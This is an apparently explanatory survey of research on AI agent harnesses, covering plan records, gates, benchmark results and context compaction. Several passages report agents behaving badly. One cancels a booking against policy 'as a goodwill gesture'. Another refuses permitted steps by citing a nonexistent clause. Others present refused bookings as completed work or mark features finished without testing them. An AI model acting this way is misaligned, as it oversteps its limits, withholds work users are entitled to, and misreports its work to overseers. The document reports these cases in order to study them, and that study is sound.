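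Zhang and colleagues define the project's state as a graph, G = (V, E, σ, α). V is the set of steps, and E contains the pair (u, v) whenever step v requires step u. For example, the agent may have to set up a budget code before signing the contract. σ gives each step a status, and α is the set of finished steps that the user has explicitly told the agent to redo. When the user brings up a step, its status determines the right response.

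| Status | When a step has it | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled | The user has cancelled it | Decline |
| Done | A receipt for it exists | Confirm that it is done, and repeat it only if the user orders a redo |
| Blocked | At least one prerequisite isn't done | Name what is missing |
| To do | None of the above applies | Do it once |

Each step has a completion code that appears only in the brief, the opening message that sets out the plan. Each request includes a new work order number. To carry out a step, the agent writes a receipt, a line containing both, such as "ref RC-4808/#W1941". The code shows that the agent did the right step, and the number shows that it wrote the line for this request instead of copying an old one.

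The harness marks a step done only when it has a valid receipt, because a model's output can describe work that never happened, and an instruction to do the work isn't evidence that it was done. If the toner agent writes "I have ordered the toner", its harness should leave the step open until the supplier returns an order number.

### Four ways to use the record

In the transcript condition, the agent has only the brief and the conversation so far. In the checklist condition, the harness adds an exact list of the steps and their statuses to every user message. In the directive condition, the harness works out which step the user means and adds a single instruction, for instance to do the step now or to decline because it is cancelled. The enforcement condition keeps these instructions and adds a gate that checks each receipt line and does not record it if the step is cancelled, blocked, or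 already done with no order to redo it.

Directives and enforcement rely on extra model calls. The model turns the brief into a graph and updates the graph when the plan changes. For each request, another call, the matcher, identifies which step the request concerns and whether the user has ordered a redo. Errors in either kind of call can't affect the checklist, because it comes straight from the program that generated the project.

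Each project has 44 user messages, including several traps. In one project, the agent obtained an insurance certificate at turn 15 under work order #W1941. At turn 20, the user asked it to sort out the delivery insurance and gave a new number, #W7375. Under the brief, each step happens once, and the agent should confirm a finished step, not book it again, unless the user explicitly orders a redo. Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba running without reasoning, responded as follows.

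| Condition | What the harness added | The agent's reply | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Nothing | A receipt line with the new number | Booked twice |
| Checklist | A list with the step marked done | A remark that the checklist has the step as done, then a receipt line with the new number | Booked twice |
| Directive | An instruction not to redo the step | A statement that the step was completed under the old number | Correct |
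| Enforcement | The same instruction, with the gate in place | The old receipt, labelled as previously recorded | Correct |

The gate had nothing to block here, because the instruction was enough. Much later, at turn 37, the user reported a problem with the certificate and ordered the step redone, so repeating it was then correct.

Zhang and colleagues had three separate sessions of Claude Fable 5 judge 94 of the requests with a new number against the rule in the brief. By majority vote, the sessions classed 90 as mentions of finished work and none as new orders, although a new number can make a request look like one.

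### Success rates

A project counts as a success only if the agent handles every request correctly. The table gives the success rate over 128 projects per condition. The 15-step projects had a higher density of prerequisites.

| Model and project | Transcript | Checklist | Directive | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, 10 steps | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-235B, 15 steps | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
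| Qwen3-235B with reasoning, 10 steps | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-235B with reasoning, 15 steps | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, 10 steps | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, 15 steps | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.97 |

Requiring a whole project to be free of mistakes is a strict standard. With the transcript alone and no reasoning, Qwen3-235B handled 91% of the individual requests in the ten-step projects correctly, but completed only 38% of the projects without a mistake.

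The enforcement score is weak evidence about the agent, because a program with no memory that books everything the user asks for scores 0.99 behind the same gate.

Part of the gap between the other conditions comes from how the test counts a booking. The agent sometimes correctly declined a step but quoted a receipt line with the new number in its refusal, which the main scoring counts as doing the step. When Zhang and colleagues excluded these cases, the four scores for ten steps became 0.50, 0.79, 0.90 and 0.98. The checklist then did much better than the transcript. It still scored lower than directives, but the difference was not statistically significant with ten steps, though it was with 15.

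A version with software tools removes the ambiguity, because the agent either calls a tool or doesn't. Across 50 ten-step projects, Qwen3-235B scored 0.34 with the transcript, 0.62 with the checklist, 0.96 with directives and 0.98 with enforcement. The checklist cut repeated steps from 39 to 2. More than half of the remaining errors were steps done before their prerequisites. This version gives better evidence for directives than the main test, although its tools only wrote to files and never failed.

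### What reasoning changes

Reasoning before each reply helped most when the agent had only the transcript. In the ten-step projects, the score with only the transcript rose from 0.38 to 0.80, the same as with the checklist. Directives and enforcement no longer differed significantly.

But reasoning helped more when the brief stated that each step should happen once. Under an earlier brief that lacked this rule, Qwen3-235B scored 0.27 without reasoning and 0.29 with it. With reasoning and only the transcript, DeepSeek V4 Pro, a stronger model, completed 16 of 32 projects under the earlier brief and all 32 once the rule was added. Without reasoning, the rule raised its count only from 4 to 11. A capable reasoning model with clear instructions may therefore need no separate plan record for projects of this size, which is consistent with Anthropic's decision about the to-do list.

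Reasoning also introduced some errors. In runs with the gate, Qwen3-235B refused a step 17 times although the directive told it to go ahead. Twelve of these refusals happened with reasoning on, and in nine of them the model cited a nonexistent clause about a terminated project.

### Why an accurate checklist fails

Zhang and colleagues replayed 248 turns in which Qwen3-235B, without reasoning, received a new request for a finished step. They changed one part of the prompt at a time and sampled eight replies for each version.

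| Change to the prompt | Replies that booked the step again |
|---|---|
| None | 21% |
| Checklist added to the user's message | 10% |
| Checklist added to the opening instructions | 21% |
| Directive added to the user's message | 1% |
| Directive added to the opening instructions | 9% |
| Agent's earlier receipt rewritten as ordinary prose | 36% |
| Agent's earlier reply erased | 79% |

In a separate replay without random sampling, the model booked the step again 52 times with the original prompt. In 42 of these cases, its reply never mentioned that the step was done. The checklist showed that it was, but the model checked only whether the prerequisites were complete, then went ahead. A directive leaves the model much less to work out from the checklist.

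Moving the directives from the user's message to the opening instructions lowered success in full ten-step projects from 0.84 to 0.39. This result supports Ji's habit of repeating the plan near the end of the prompt, which also suits prompt caching.

Qwen3.6-35B failed differently. In 58 of its 103 repeat bookings, it wrote that the step was already done and that it would not book it again, then wrote the receipt line anyway. When the action was a tool call instead of a line of text, it repeated finished steps in only 2% of replies, so it would repeat real work less often than its poor scores with the transcript and checklist suggest.

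### A ledger the agent writes itself

Zhang and colleagues also instructed the agent, in its brief, to keep a ledger by writing a line with a step's code and status whenever something changed. The harness put this ledger where the checklist would have gone. Although nobody checked the entries, the agent scored higher with the ledger than with the accurate checklist, at 0.70 against 0.55 with ten steps and 0.79 against 0.59 with 15.

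Their explanation is that writing a status commits the model to it more strongly than reading one does. The replays partly support this, since the agent repeated far more steps when its own receipt was missing from the transcript. Writing the ledger may also have given a model without reasoning some useful intermediate text, as in the locking experiment.

But much of this advantage may come from how the test counts bookings. When refusals that quote a receipt are excluded, the ledger scores 0.81 and the checklist 0.79 with ten steps, and 0.80 and 0.77 with 15.

 

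The agent also ignored its own ledger at times. Across the two project sizes, it repeated steps in 46 turns, and in 44 of those its ledger already listed the step as done.

### Retrieval instead of a plan record

Two memory systems did worse than the ledger. One retrieved the five past exchanges most similar to the new request. The other, Mem0, used a model to extract facts from the conversation and retrieved those. Zhang and colleagues tried each system with the full transcript and, separately, with only the brief and the last two exchanges.

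| Record available to Qwen3-235B | 10 steps | 15 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Similar exchanges, replacing the transcript | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Mem0, replacing the transcript | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Similar exchanges, added to the transcript | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Mem0, added to the transcript | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Checklist | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Agent's own ledger | 0.70 | 0.79 |

Retrieval failed almost every time when used as a replacement, mostly because the agent left out steps it should have done. The agent needs the status of all of a step's prerequisites to decide whether the step is blocked, but a search for text resembling the request may not return them.

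Adding similar exchanges to the full transcript helped because they often put the agent's original receipt, word for word, right beside the new request. When the agent repeated a step, its receipt was never among the retrieved exchanges. Mem0 paraphrased the same kind of fact, and the agent often booked the step again even when the paraphrase included the step and its receipt number.

### Where directives and gates fail

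When instructed not to do a step, Qwen3.6-35B complied 85% of the time, Qwen3-235B 95% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 100%.

A gate can block a wrong action whatever the model does, but it can't make the agent take a right one, so most of the errors under enforcement were omissions. Of 68 omissions by Qwen3-235B, 35 happened because the graph wrongly marked a step as blocked. When Zhang and colleagues deliberately corrupted the gate's records, success fell from 0.98 to 0.72 with an average of 0.8 errors in the records per project, and to 0.41 with about two. The project failed in all 12 cases where the only error was a single step falsely marked as done.

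The matcher is another weak point. It almost never made a mistake in the main test, where requests used a fixed set of wordings. When Zhang and colleagues had another model rephrase the requests for 64 of the 15-step projects, the matcher's accuracy fell only to about 98%. But success fell from 0.92 to 0.58 with directives and from 1.00 to 0.78 with enforcement, while the transcript and checklist scores didn't change significantly. Most of the mistakes came from one phrase, "the major equipment acquisition", which the matcher matched to a different equipment step. The harness then reported to the agent that the step was already done or blocked, and the agent accepted this. With the transcript alone, the same model interpreted the phrase correctly.

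Refusals can also mislead the user. In the main design, the agent received notice of a refusal only with the next message, after its reply had gone out. In one set of projects, 70 of Qwen3.6-35B's 86 refused bookings looked like completed work. Telling the agent immediately, so that it could rewrite its reply, reduced this to 0 of 89 without affecting success.

### Airline bookings

Zhang and colleagues also tested the gate on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from a simulated customer. The agent has a policy document with rules on cancellations, changes and compensation, but the booking tools don't enforce all of them. A model turned the document into 16 rules, and the gate checked every change to a booking against these rules and the current database.

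Qwen3-235B attempted 50 tasks twice in each of four conditions.

| How the rules reached the agent | Success | Rule-breaking changes |
|---|---|---|
| Policy document only | 0.39 | 26 |
| Relevant facts and rules also shown | 0.52 | 4 |
| Notice that the agent could override | 0.49 | 8 |
| Gate | 0.54 | 0 |

The gate's improvement of 0.15 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.26, and the three methods are too close to rank by success. They differ more clearly in how many violations they let through. In one task, the agent received a notice that a cancellation broke the rules, but cancelled anyway "as a goodwill gesture" because the customer claimed a colleague had promised the cancellation.

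With Qwen3.6-35B, a smaller but newer model, the gate made no significant difference (0.730 without it and 0.755 with it). Only 3.5% of this model's attempts broke a rule that the gate could detect, compared with 24% for Qwen3-235B. Its mistakes were usually wrong details, such as the wrong flight or payment method, in changes that the policy allowed.

Automatically generated rules can block correct changes. The rules used in these runs would have blocked none of the 49 changes in the benchmark's reference solutions, but another set, which a model produced from the same document with an earlier version of the rule format, would have blocked ten.

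### Recognising the right moment

PM-Bench tests whether an agent remembers to do something when the time comes. It simulates a week in 80 steps. Each step describes a scene and offers a menu of tasks, and the agent has to pick the ones that are due. The cue for a task may be an event in the scene, a time, or a condition the agent has to look up. The clock is hidden until the agent checks it. Finished tasks disappear from the menu, so the agent can't repeat them.

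The harness kept a record of each task, its cue and its status. Zhang and colleagues tested one gate that refused any task the matcher didn't classify as due, and another that refused only tasks the record listed as done or cancelled. The scores below run from 0 to 1, and both missed tasks and wrong choices lower them.

| Condition | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.67 | 0.63 |
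| Agent's own ledger | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Record shown | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Directives | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Gate based on the matcher's judgement | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Gate based on status alone | 0.72 | 0.66 |

Showing the agent the record worked as well as or better than every other method. It reduced Qwen3-235B's false alarms from about eight per run to one, probably because the record gave the agent the exact condition for each task. But it didn't prompt the agent to look up hidden conditions, and the agent missed all 15 tasks that depended on them. Directives made the agent check the clock more often and miss fewer tasks, but only 72% of the matcher's announcements were right, and the agent usually acted on the wrong ones too.

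The gate based on the matcher's judgement was harmful with Qwen3.6-35B because it refused about 22 choices per run, 17 of which were correct. These are averages over four runs of the same simulated week, so another week could produce a different ranking.

### When each method pays

A gate is most useful when the harness can decide from its own records whether an action is allowed. The toner agent's harness has the supplier's confirmation of order 812, so it can refuse a second order without interpreting anything. But if the manager has asked for extra toner "before the big mailing", the harness should show the request to the model and let it judge whether a mailing is coming up.

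A gate may be worth having when an action is expensive or hard to undo, even if the model seldom breaks the rules. On the airline tasks, the gate barely changed Qwen3.6-35B's success rate but cut its rule-breaking changes from seven to none.

Showing the record is safer when the harness often misinterprets requests, because the model can still read the user's own words. Directives are worth adding when the matcher is reliable and the model tends to miss what the record implies. For a strong reasoning model, stating the rules clearly in the brief takes less work than any of these and may be enough.

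A harness can also switch between methods. Zhang and colleagues wrote a simple check for defects in the graph, such as a missing completion code or a cancelled step that other steps still require. The check flagged every project in which the gate had wrongly blocked a step that the agent then left undone. In flagged projects, the harness could give directives without enforcing them. Zhang and colleagues also recommend that a gate show which step it has matched to the user's message, and request clarification when the match is unclear.

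## CompAct-Bench: replacing the history with a summary

A plan record can stay in the prompt for a whole task, but the transcript of a long task eventually grows too long. Compaction replaces the transcript with a shorter version, usually a summary written by a model, so that the agent can continue the task. MemGPT did this on a small scale when it summarised the messages leaving its queue. Claude Code compacts automatically as the prompt nears its limit, or when the user types /compact. *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents can still finish their work after compaction.

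### From a full prompt to a summary

Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CompactionRL*, describe the steps for their own coding agent. Claude Code's compaction follows the same outline.

1. The harness compares the length of the history, |h|, with the budget C. It starts a compaction when C − |h| falls below a threshold. In their experiments C was 64,000 or 80,000 tokens, and the threshold was 10,240.
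2. The harness adds an instruction to the end of the history. It asks for the original goal, the completed actions, important observations, unresolved errors, the current state and plausible next steps.
3. The model that has been doing the work writes the summary.
4. The harness builds a new prompt from its standing instructions, the summary and the last two steps word for word. A step is an action together with its result, so the cut never separates the two.
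5. The agent continues from the new prompt. When that fills up as well, the next summary has to cover the previous summary and everything since.

In Li and colleagues' formula, the new prompt doesn't include the user's original request, so the request is lost unless the summary restates it. The CompAct-Bench harness copies the request word for word, which is safer.

After three months, the toner agent's summary might read, "Order 812 is open with the second supplier, whom the manager approved. The next step is to confirm delivery." It leaves out the note about Fridays, and nothing in the new prompt shows that anything is missing.

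### Deleting old tool results

A harness can also save space through observation masking, which deletes old tool results but keeps the agent's thoughts and actions. Masking needs no extra model call and can't add a false statement to the prompt. The prompt still shows which files the agent opened, so the agent can open them again. But the harness deletes results by age alone, and the remaining text keeps growing, so masking only delays running out of space.

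In *The Complexity Trap* (2025), Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues found that masking was as efficient as summarising. In *Does an Agent's History Tell You When Compaction Will Hurt?* (2026), Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite *The Complexity Trap* for the point that summaries can hide signs of failure, so the agent carries on for longer.

*Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* includes a similar comparison for web search. Whenever the history reached 30% of the context window, the harness summarised it, deleted all of it, or deleted everything except the last three turns. The table gives the average accuracy on three sets of search questions.

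| Treatment of the history | GLM-4.7-Flash | MiniMax-M2.5 | MiMo-V2-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 36.6% | 54.6% | 48.9% |
| Delete everything | 38.2% | 57.5% | 52.1% |
| Keep the last three turns | 41.2% | 59.6% | 55.4% |
| Summarise | 41.5% | 59.3% | 54.7% |

Keeping three turns worked as well as a summary. Even deleting the whole history worked better than keeping all of it, probably because of context rot and because a search agent that has lost its history can start again. The toner agent can't safely start again, since its actions have already changed something in the world.

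### How CompAct-Bench works

The benchmark has 200 tasks: 79 search questions from BrowseComp, 96 real bug reports on Python projects from SWE-bench, and 25 office tasks from a private set called CompanyBench. Claude Opus 4.8 did the searching and coding, and a GPT-5.5 Codex agent did the office work. Chen and colleagues kept only tasks that the agent had solved in all three attempts.

For each task, CompAct-Bench took one successful run and cut it a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. The model under test then summarized everything before the cut in about 10% as many characters. The harness restored the files to their state at the cut and gave the original agent the task, the summary and an instruction to continue. The agent could take at most as many actions as the original run took after the cut, and it had three tries with each summary.

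Twelve models wrote summaries. The table shows the best four, the worst, and the average of all twelve.

| Model writing the summary | Search | Coding | Office | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.0% | 81.2% | 40.0% | 68.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 57.0% | 75.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 50.6% | 79.2% | 32.0% | 62.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.9% | 76.0% | 20.0% | 59.5% |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 31.6% | 67.7% | 8.0% | 46.0% |
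| Average of twelve | 43.2% | 74.2% | 32.0% | 56.7% |

The overall scores are uncertain by about six points either way, so the benchmark separates the best from the worst but can't rank the top few.

### The limit on actions

In each kind of task, more than nine in ten failures happened because the agent reached the limit on actions, not because it gave a wrong answer with actions left. This makes it doubtful that compaction made the agent fail 43% of the tasks it could otherwise do.

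Even if a summary lost nothing, the new continuation would differ from the original by chance, and it would be about as likely to need more actions as fewer. Many of these continuations, perhaps approaching half, would then exceed the limit. An agent that passes three attempts out of three solves the task reliably, but it may take a different number of actions each time. None of the reported conditions gives the agent its full history under the same limit, so we don't know how much of the 43% is due to the summaries. Comparisons between the twelve models are sounder, since they all faced the same limit.

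One of the search tasks shows the difficulty. The agent had to find the name of a yacht whose pennant a seabird had attacked. It had three actions left after the cut, exactly as many as the original run had used from that point. The answer, "Seeker 1", had already appeared among some spam in the search results. Nine summaries left it out, the other three treated it as spam, and every continuation ran out of actions. But the original agent hadn't followed up that search result either. It found the name by opening a bird society's publication, and after one of the summaries the agent found the same publication just before its last action. With a few more actions it might well have succeeded, although Chen and colleagues present the task as a case of omission.

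### Why search and coding differ

As the cut moved later, average success on search fell from 52.9% to 42.6% and then 34.6%, while on coding it rose from 64.0% to 72.7% and then 86.1%. Later summaries had to cover more history in both cases, so the length of the history can't explain the difference.

Chen and colleagues' explanation is that an agent fixing a bug stores much of its progress in the files it edits, which compaction doesn't touch. A search agent doesn't change the web, so its progress is recorded only in its transcript. To test this, they ran the agent without any summary, and for coding they also tried giving it the unedited files.

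| Condition after the cut | Early cut | Middle cut | Late cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, no summary | 26.9% | 15.4% | 7.4% |
| Search, with summary | 52.9% | 42.6% | 34.6% |
| Coding, original files, no summary | 48.5% | 35.5% | 15.6% |
| Coding, edited files, no summary | 66.7% | 58.1% | 71.9% |
| Coding, edited files, with summary | 64.0% | 72.7% | 86.1% |

With the late cut, the edited files alone raised success on coding by 56 points, and the summary added another 14. With the early cut, the summary added nothing, perhaps because there was little to summarize. The agent succeeded on 86.9% of the tasks in which it had already edited a file, compared with 53.0% of the others.

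The search figures need a more careful reading. Later cuts leave fewer actions, so an agent with no summary also does worse, and the two search rows fall almost in parallel. The summary is worth 26 or 27 points at every cut. Later summaries were therefore about as useful as early ones, but they should have been more useful, because the agent had made more progress by then. (Each task has only one cut, so the columns also compare different tasks, about 30 in each group.)

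### What summaries leave out

To see what the summaries lost, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol list the information needed to continue each task and check each summary against the list. The lists averaged 28 items. The researchers reviewed some of the model's judgements by hand. The summaries preserved 69.1% of the items, omitted 25.3% and distorted 5.6%.

Omissions tend to make the agent repeat work. In one coding task, SymPy, a Python library for algebra, lost the factor y − 1 when it factored (x − 1)(y − 1) with a certain option. The agent traced this to a routine that took the derivative only with respect to the first variable, and found an existing function, `dmp_diff_in`, that can use any variable. The cut came before the agent had edited anything, with eight actions left.

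All twelve summaries contained the correct diagnosis, and eight also named the function. The agent fixed the bug after four of those eight. It never fixed the bug after the four summaries that didn't name the function, because it spent about half its actions finding the function again. The agent hadn't yet written what it had learned to any file, so that information was as easy to lose as the results of a web search.

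### What summaries distort

Distortions are rarer per item but more insidious, because the agent has no reason to check. One question asked about a school with a Latin name, founded in the 1990s by merging a girls' school and a boys' school. Just before the cut, the agent had come across Emmanuel College in Australia, formed in 1991 from two such schools. But "Emmanuel" is Hebrew, and the original agent kept looking until it found Veritas College in South Africa.

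GLM 5.3 Flash put the heading "Answer Identified" above Emmanuel College in its summary, and the agent submitted the wrong answer after two actions. Summaries from ten of the twelve models led mostly to wrong answers. The agent reached the right answer after the two summaries that kept other candidates open, although in one case it did so by finding a web page that reproduced the benchmark question.

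A summary can also mislead even when all its facts are correct. Another question concerned a medical article with seven authors, and the agent had found a promising one with eight. All twelve summaries recorded the mismatch. Three presented the article as ruled out and a fourth only noted the problem, and the agent succeeded after each of these four. The other eight left open whether the article was the right one. After five of those, the agent used all 39 of its remaining actions without finishing. This is a single task, but it suggests that a summary should record what the agent decided as well as what it found.

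Summarising can improve on the original run. After 145 rounds of searching for a literary critic, one agent had no candidate. GPT-5.6 Sol condensed about 700,000 characters of mostly useless search results and picked out two that the agent had passed over. With that summary, the agent confirmed the answer in three actions, compared with 49 in the original run.

### How harsh the 10% target is

The target leaves very few tokens for the summary. Histories at the early coding cut averaged 2,300 tokens, so the summary gets about 230, the length of a long paragraph. Complete runs averaged 8,800 tokens for coding and 35,300 for search. Few harnesses would compact histories this short, and with a million-token window there is no need to.

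As a ratio, 10% is less unusual. In *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents*, summaries of search histories were 20 to 80 times shorter than the originals. Chen and colleagues also asked three models for longer summaries. For the office tasks, whose histories were about 272,000 characters long, the summaries were 12–14% of the original length whether the target was 20% or 80%. Models will apparently cut a long history to near the benchmark's 10% target even without being told to.

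Two other features make the test harder than ordinary compaction. The agent doesn't get its last few steps word for word, whereas in Li and colleagues' harness it does. The model also has to hit the target almost exactly, so it rewrote each summary several times, averaging about five to twelve calls depending on the model. The results are probably a better guide to which models summarise well than to how often compaction fails in everyday use.

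### Instructions that change in the summary

Losing a limit set by the user can make the agent do something the user has ruled out, whereas losing a search result wastes time. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a coding run. The agent was asked to remove calls to a function from a.py but keep them in b.py. It had finished with a.py when the harness compacted the history. The summary contained the instruction "Remove the function from everywhere", so the agent removed the calls from b.py too, and the tests failed.

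Copying the original request into every new prompt would reduce this risk, but users also give instructions partway through a task. If the toner agent's manager writes in the second week that any order above $500 needs approval, a harness that copies only the first message will lose that rule if the summary omits it. Keeping every user message would take little room in most tasks, because tool results make up most of a transcript. If a program can check a rule, the harness can also enforce it with a gate like the one in the project-plan experiment, which doesn't depend on the summary.

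Even when the request is copied, a summary can add conditions to it. The school question didn't mention a gold rush, but the agent guessed early on that the town was a gold-rush town. All twelve summaries presented this guess as part of the task, and some continuations chose or rejected schools because of it, even though the actual question was in the same prompt.

### Training the agent and its summaries together

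A model can learn to write better summaries if it is trained on whether the task later succeeds. Li and colleagues first checked that summaries affect success enough to justify this training. They kept GLM-4.7-Flash as the coding agent and changed only the model that wrote its summaries. Success on 200 SWE-bench tasks ranged from 49.0% to 55.5%.

CompactionRL uses reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely if they lead to a reward. The only reward is for solving the task, and it applies to the summaries as well as the actions. Compaction splits a run into segments, and if each were trained separately, an early summary would get as much credit as if the task had ended right after it. Li and colleagues therefore multiply the credit A for each segment by

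(γλ)ᴺ,

where N is the number of trained tokens the model wrote in later segments and γλ is a discount factor slightly below 1. Without this correction, the larger of their two models dropped from 66.4% to 63.0% on SWE-bench.

| Model and training, with compaction on | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash, no further training | 50.5% | 13.5% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, training on actions only | 54.5% | 12.4% |
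| GLM-4.7-Flash, training on actions and summaries | 56.0% | 20.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, no further training | 59.8% | 21.3% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, training on actions only | 64.5% | 21.7% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, training on actions and summaries | 66.4% | 26.2% |

On SWE-bench, most of the gain came from training the model to work from summaries. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, nearly all of the gain came from training the model to write the summaries, which became longer and more detailed.

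GLM-5.2 was trained partly with CompactionRL, but it came only ninth of twelve in CompAct-Bench, with 52.0%. This doesn't directly refute the method, because CompactionRL trains a model to write summaries for itself, mostly about code, while in the benchmark GLM-5.2 wrote them for a different model. Its coding score was about average, and its worst results were on search.

The reward at the end of a task is a weak signal about any one summary, because so much else happens in between. Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, add a more direct one. A good summary, they argue, should make the model act as it would have acted with the full history. If h is the full history, h̃ the compacted prompt and sⱼ everything written since the compaction, they measure the distortion as

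D = Σⱼ KL( π(· | h̃, sⱼ) ‖ π(· | h, sⱼ) ).

Here π gives the model's probabilities for the next token, and KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If D were zero, the summary would serve that model as well as the history, just as the four probabilities did for the robot in the corridor. Training rewards summaries with a low D and also pushes the actions after a compaction toward those the model would have taken with the full history.

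Compared with training on the task reward alone, this raised the success rate of Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, from 58.2% to 62.8% on search and from 46.8% to 51.1% on SWE-bench. The search result varied by about four points between runs, so the coding gain is more convincing. Rewarding the summaries without training the actions improved coding only a little and slightly lowered the search score.

The method assumes that the full history leads to good behaviour. It did for this model, which scored 49.2% on search before training with a long window and no compaction, compared with 40.7% with compaction. For the agents that did better after losing their entire history, imitating the full-history version might be a mistake.

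### Letting the agent choose the moment

A fixed threshold can trigger compaction in the middle of a calculation or just before the agent uses a result. In one maths test with regular summaries, a small model's answer changed from wrong to right after a summary 1,486 times and from right to wrong 1,009 times.

*Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* proposes asking the model at regular intervals whether to compact. The harness adds the question to the prompt with a short list of conditions. The model should compact if it has just settled part of the problem or is nearing an answer, and carry on if it is in the middle of something or stuck. It has to support its choice with quotes from the transcript. If it chooses to carry on, the harness removes the question and nothing else changes.

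This raised GLM-4.7-Flash's average search accuracy to 46.4%, from 41.5% with summarising at a fixed threshold, and the other two models gained a similar amount. It cost about half as much as keeping the full history. When GLM-4.7-Flash decided without the list of conditions, its accuracy was 41.0%, no better than with the fixed threshold. On maths, the method scored up to 18.1 points higher than no compaction but used nearly six times as many tokens. On the same test, it scored 7.4 points higher than fixed summaries that used a similar number of tokens.

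A program outside the model has more trouble choosing when to replace the history with a summary. Pakhomov and Nijkamp studied 590 compactions in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. The agent had continued from each point several times with its old prompt and several times with the summary. In 344 cases, the summary led to more errors or repeated calls in the next three actions than the old prompt did.

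In one of the worst cases, the agent was looking through payment requests. With the old prompt, none of its five continuations had trouble. With the summary, four tried to use undefined variables that the summary described, got an error, and fetched the requests again. The fifth reread a list it already had.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp then tried to predict the harmful compactions from the agent's earlier actions. Their best predictor scored 0.66, where guessing scores 0.5. Using it to block a fifth of all compactions would have avoided about a quarter of the harmful ones, hardly better than blocking a fifth at random. The data left out the order of the agent's actions and the text of the summaries, so a predictor with that information might do better. The window was also only 4,096 tokens.

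### Checking a summary against the next steps

Slipstream checks a summary against the agent's next steps instead of trying to predict whether it will do harm. The agent keeps working with the full history while another call writes the summary, and has usually taken two to four more steps by the time it is ready. A model acting as judge then checks whether the summary contains the facts those steps relied on and supports the same plan. If not, the harness repairs the summary before using it. Either way, the new prompt also includes the extra steps.

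In the b.py example, the agent with the full history would next have left b.py alone and started testing. A judge comparing that with "everywhere" can report an obvious contradiction.

With two fairly small models, Slipstream raised success by 2.6 to 8.8 points on SWE-bench and by 1.3 to 4.6 on BrowseComp, compared with stopping to compact and accepting every summary. It also shortened runs by 11% to 40%, since the agent no longer had to wait for compaction. On SWE-bench, running compaction alongside the agent without the judge kept most of the time savings but barely changed accuracy, so the accuracy gain comes from the judge's check. The coding tests compacted at only 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, which creates many chances for a bad summary to do damage. Anthropic recommends compacting at 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some kinds of work, so these low thresholds are less artificial than they may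 seem.

The check works because most errors show up quickly. Chen, Pan and colleagues observed that 97% of errors in search affected the next step, and 88% of those in coding appeared within three steps. The check can't catch an omission that matters only later. For example, if the toner agent's summary drops the rule about orders above $500 and the agent's next few steps are stock counts, those steps won't reveal the omission to the judge.

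## Anthropic's coding agents: handing work from one session to the next

An agent loses less when its transcript disappears if the important parts are already in files. CompAct-Bench found this by accident, because code that an agent had edited survived compaction. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, published in November 2025, describes a design that relies on this deliberately. The agent works on a large software project over many sessions, each starting with an empty transcript, and project files carry the state from one session to the next. The article compares this to engineers working in shifts, where each new engineer arrives with no memory of the previous shift.

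### How long builds failed

The test project was a copy of claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5 in a harness with automatic compaction, which in theory let it work indefinitely. When the prompt was only a one-line request, the agent still did not produce a production-quality application.

Early on, the agent tended to build everything at once. It often ran out of space in its context window in the middle of a feature and left the code half finished, with no notes. In the next session, the agent had to guess what had happened and spent a lot of time getting the basic application to work again. Compaction didn't prevent this, because the summaries weren't always clear enough to work from.

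Later in a project, a new session found many working features and reported that the project was finished. The mistake is understandable if the model's only evidence is the code, because code doesn't show which features are still missing. The agent also marked features as finished without testing them properly.

### The handover files

The first session, which Anthropic calls the initializer agent, has its own prompt. It creates the files that all later sessions depend on and does no ordinary feature work.

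| File | What it holds | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| feature_list.json | Every required feature, with steps for testing it and whether it passes | Building everything at once, or stopping too early |
| claude-progress.txt | A log of what each session did | Guessing what happened before |
| init.sh | The commands that start the application | Working out how to run it in every session |
| Git repository | Each saved version of the code, with a message explaining the change | Losing a working version after a bad edit |

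The feature list is a plan record, the progress file is a short process history, and the code is the system state. The list for the claude.ai copy had more than 200 entries. One describes a button that starts a new chat. The steps for testing it are to open the main page, click the button, and check that a new conversation exists, the chat area shows a welcome screen, and the conversation appears in the sidebar. The entry ends with a "passes" field, which starts as false in every entry, so a session that finds 150 entries still false has good evidence that the project isn't finished.

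Later sessions may change only the "passes" field. *How Effective Harnesses Keep Long‑Running AI Agents Productive*, ZhiKe AI's summary of Anthropic's post, says the prompt calls deleting or editing the tests unacceptable. Anthropic's engineers chose JSON, a strict data format, because their models were less likely to overwrite it than Markdown, ordinary text with light formatting. Bad edits are still possible despite the format and the wording, but a harness could reject them with a gate like the one in the project-plan experiment.

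### The start of a session

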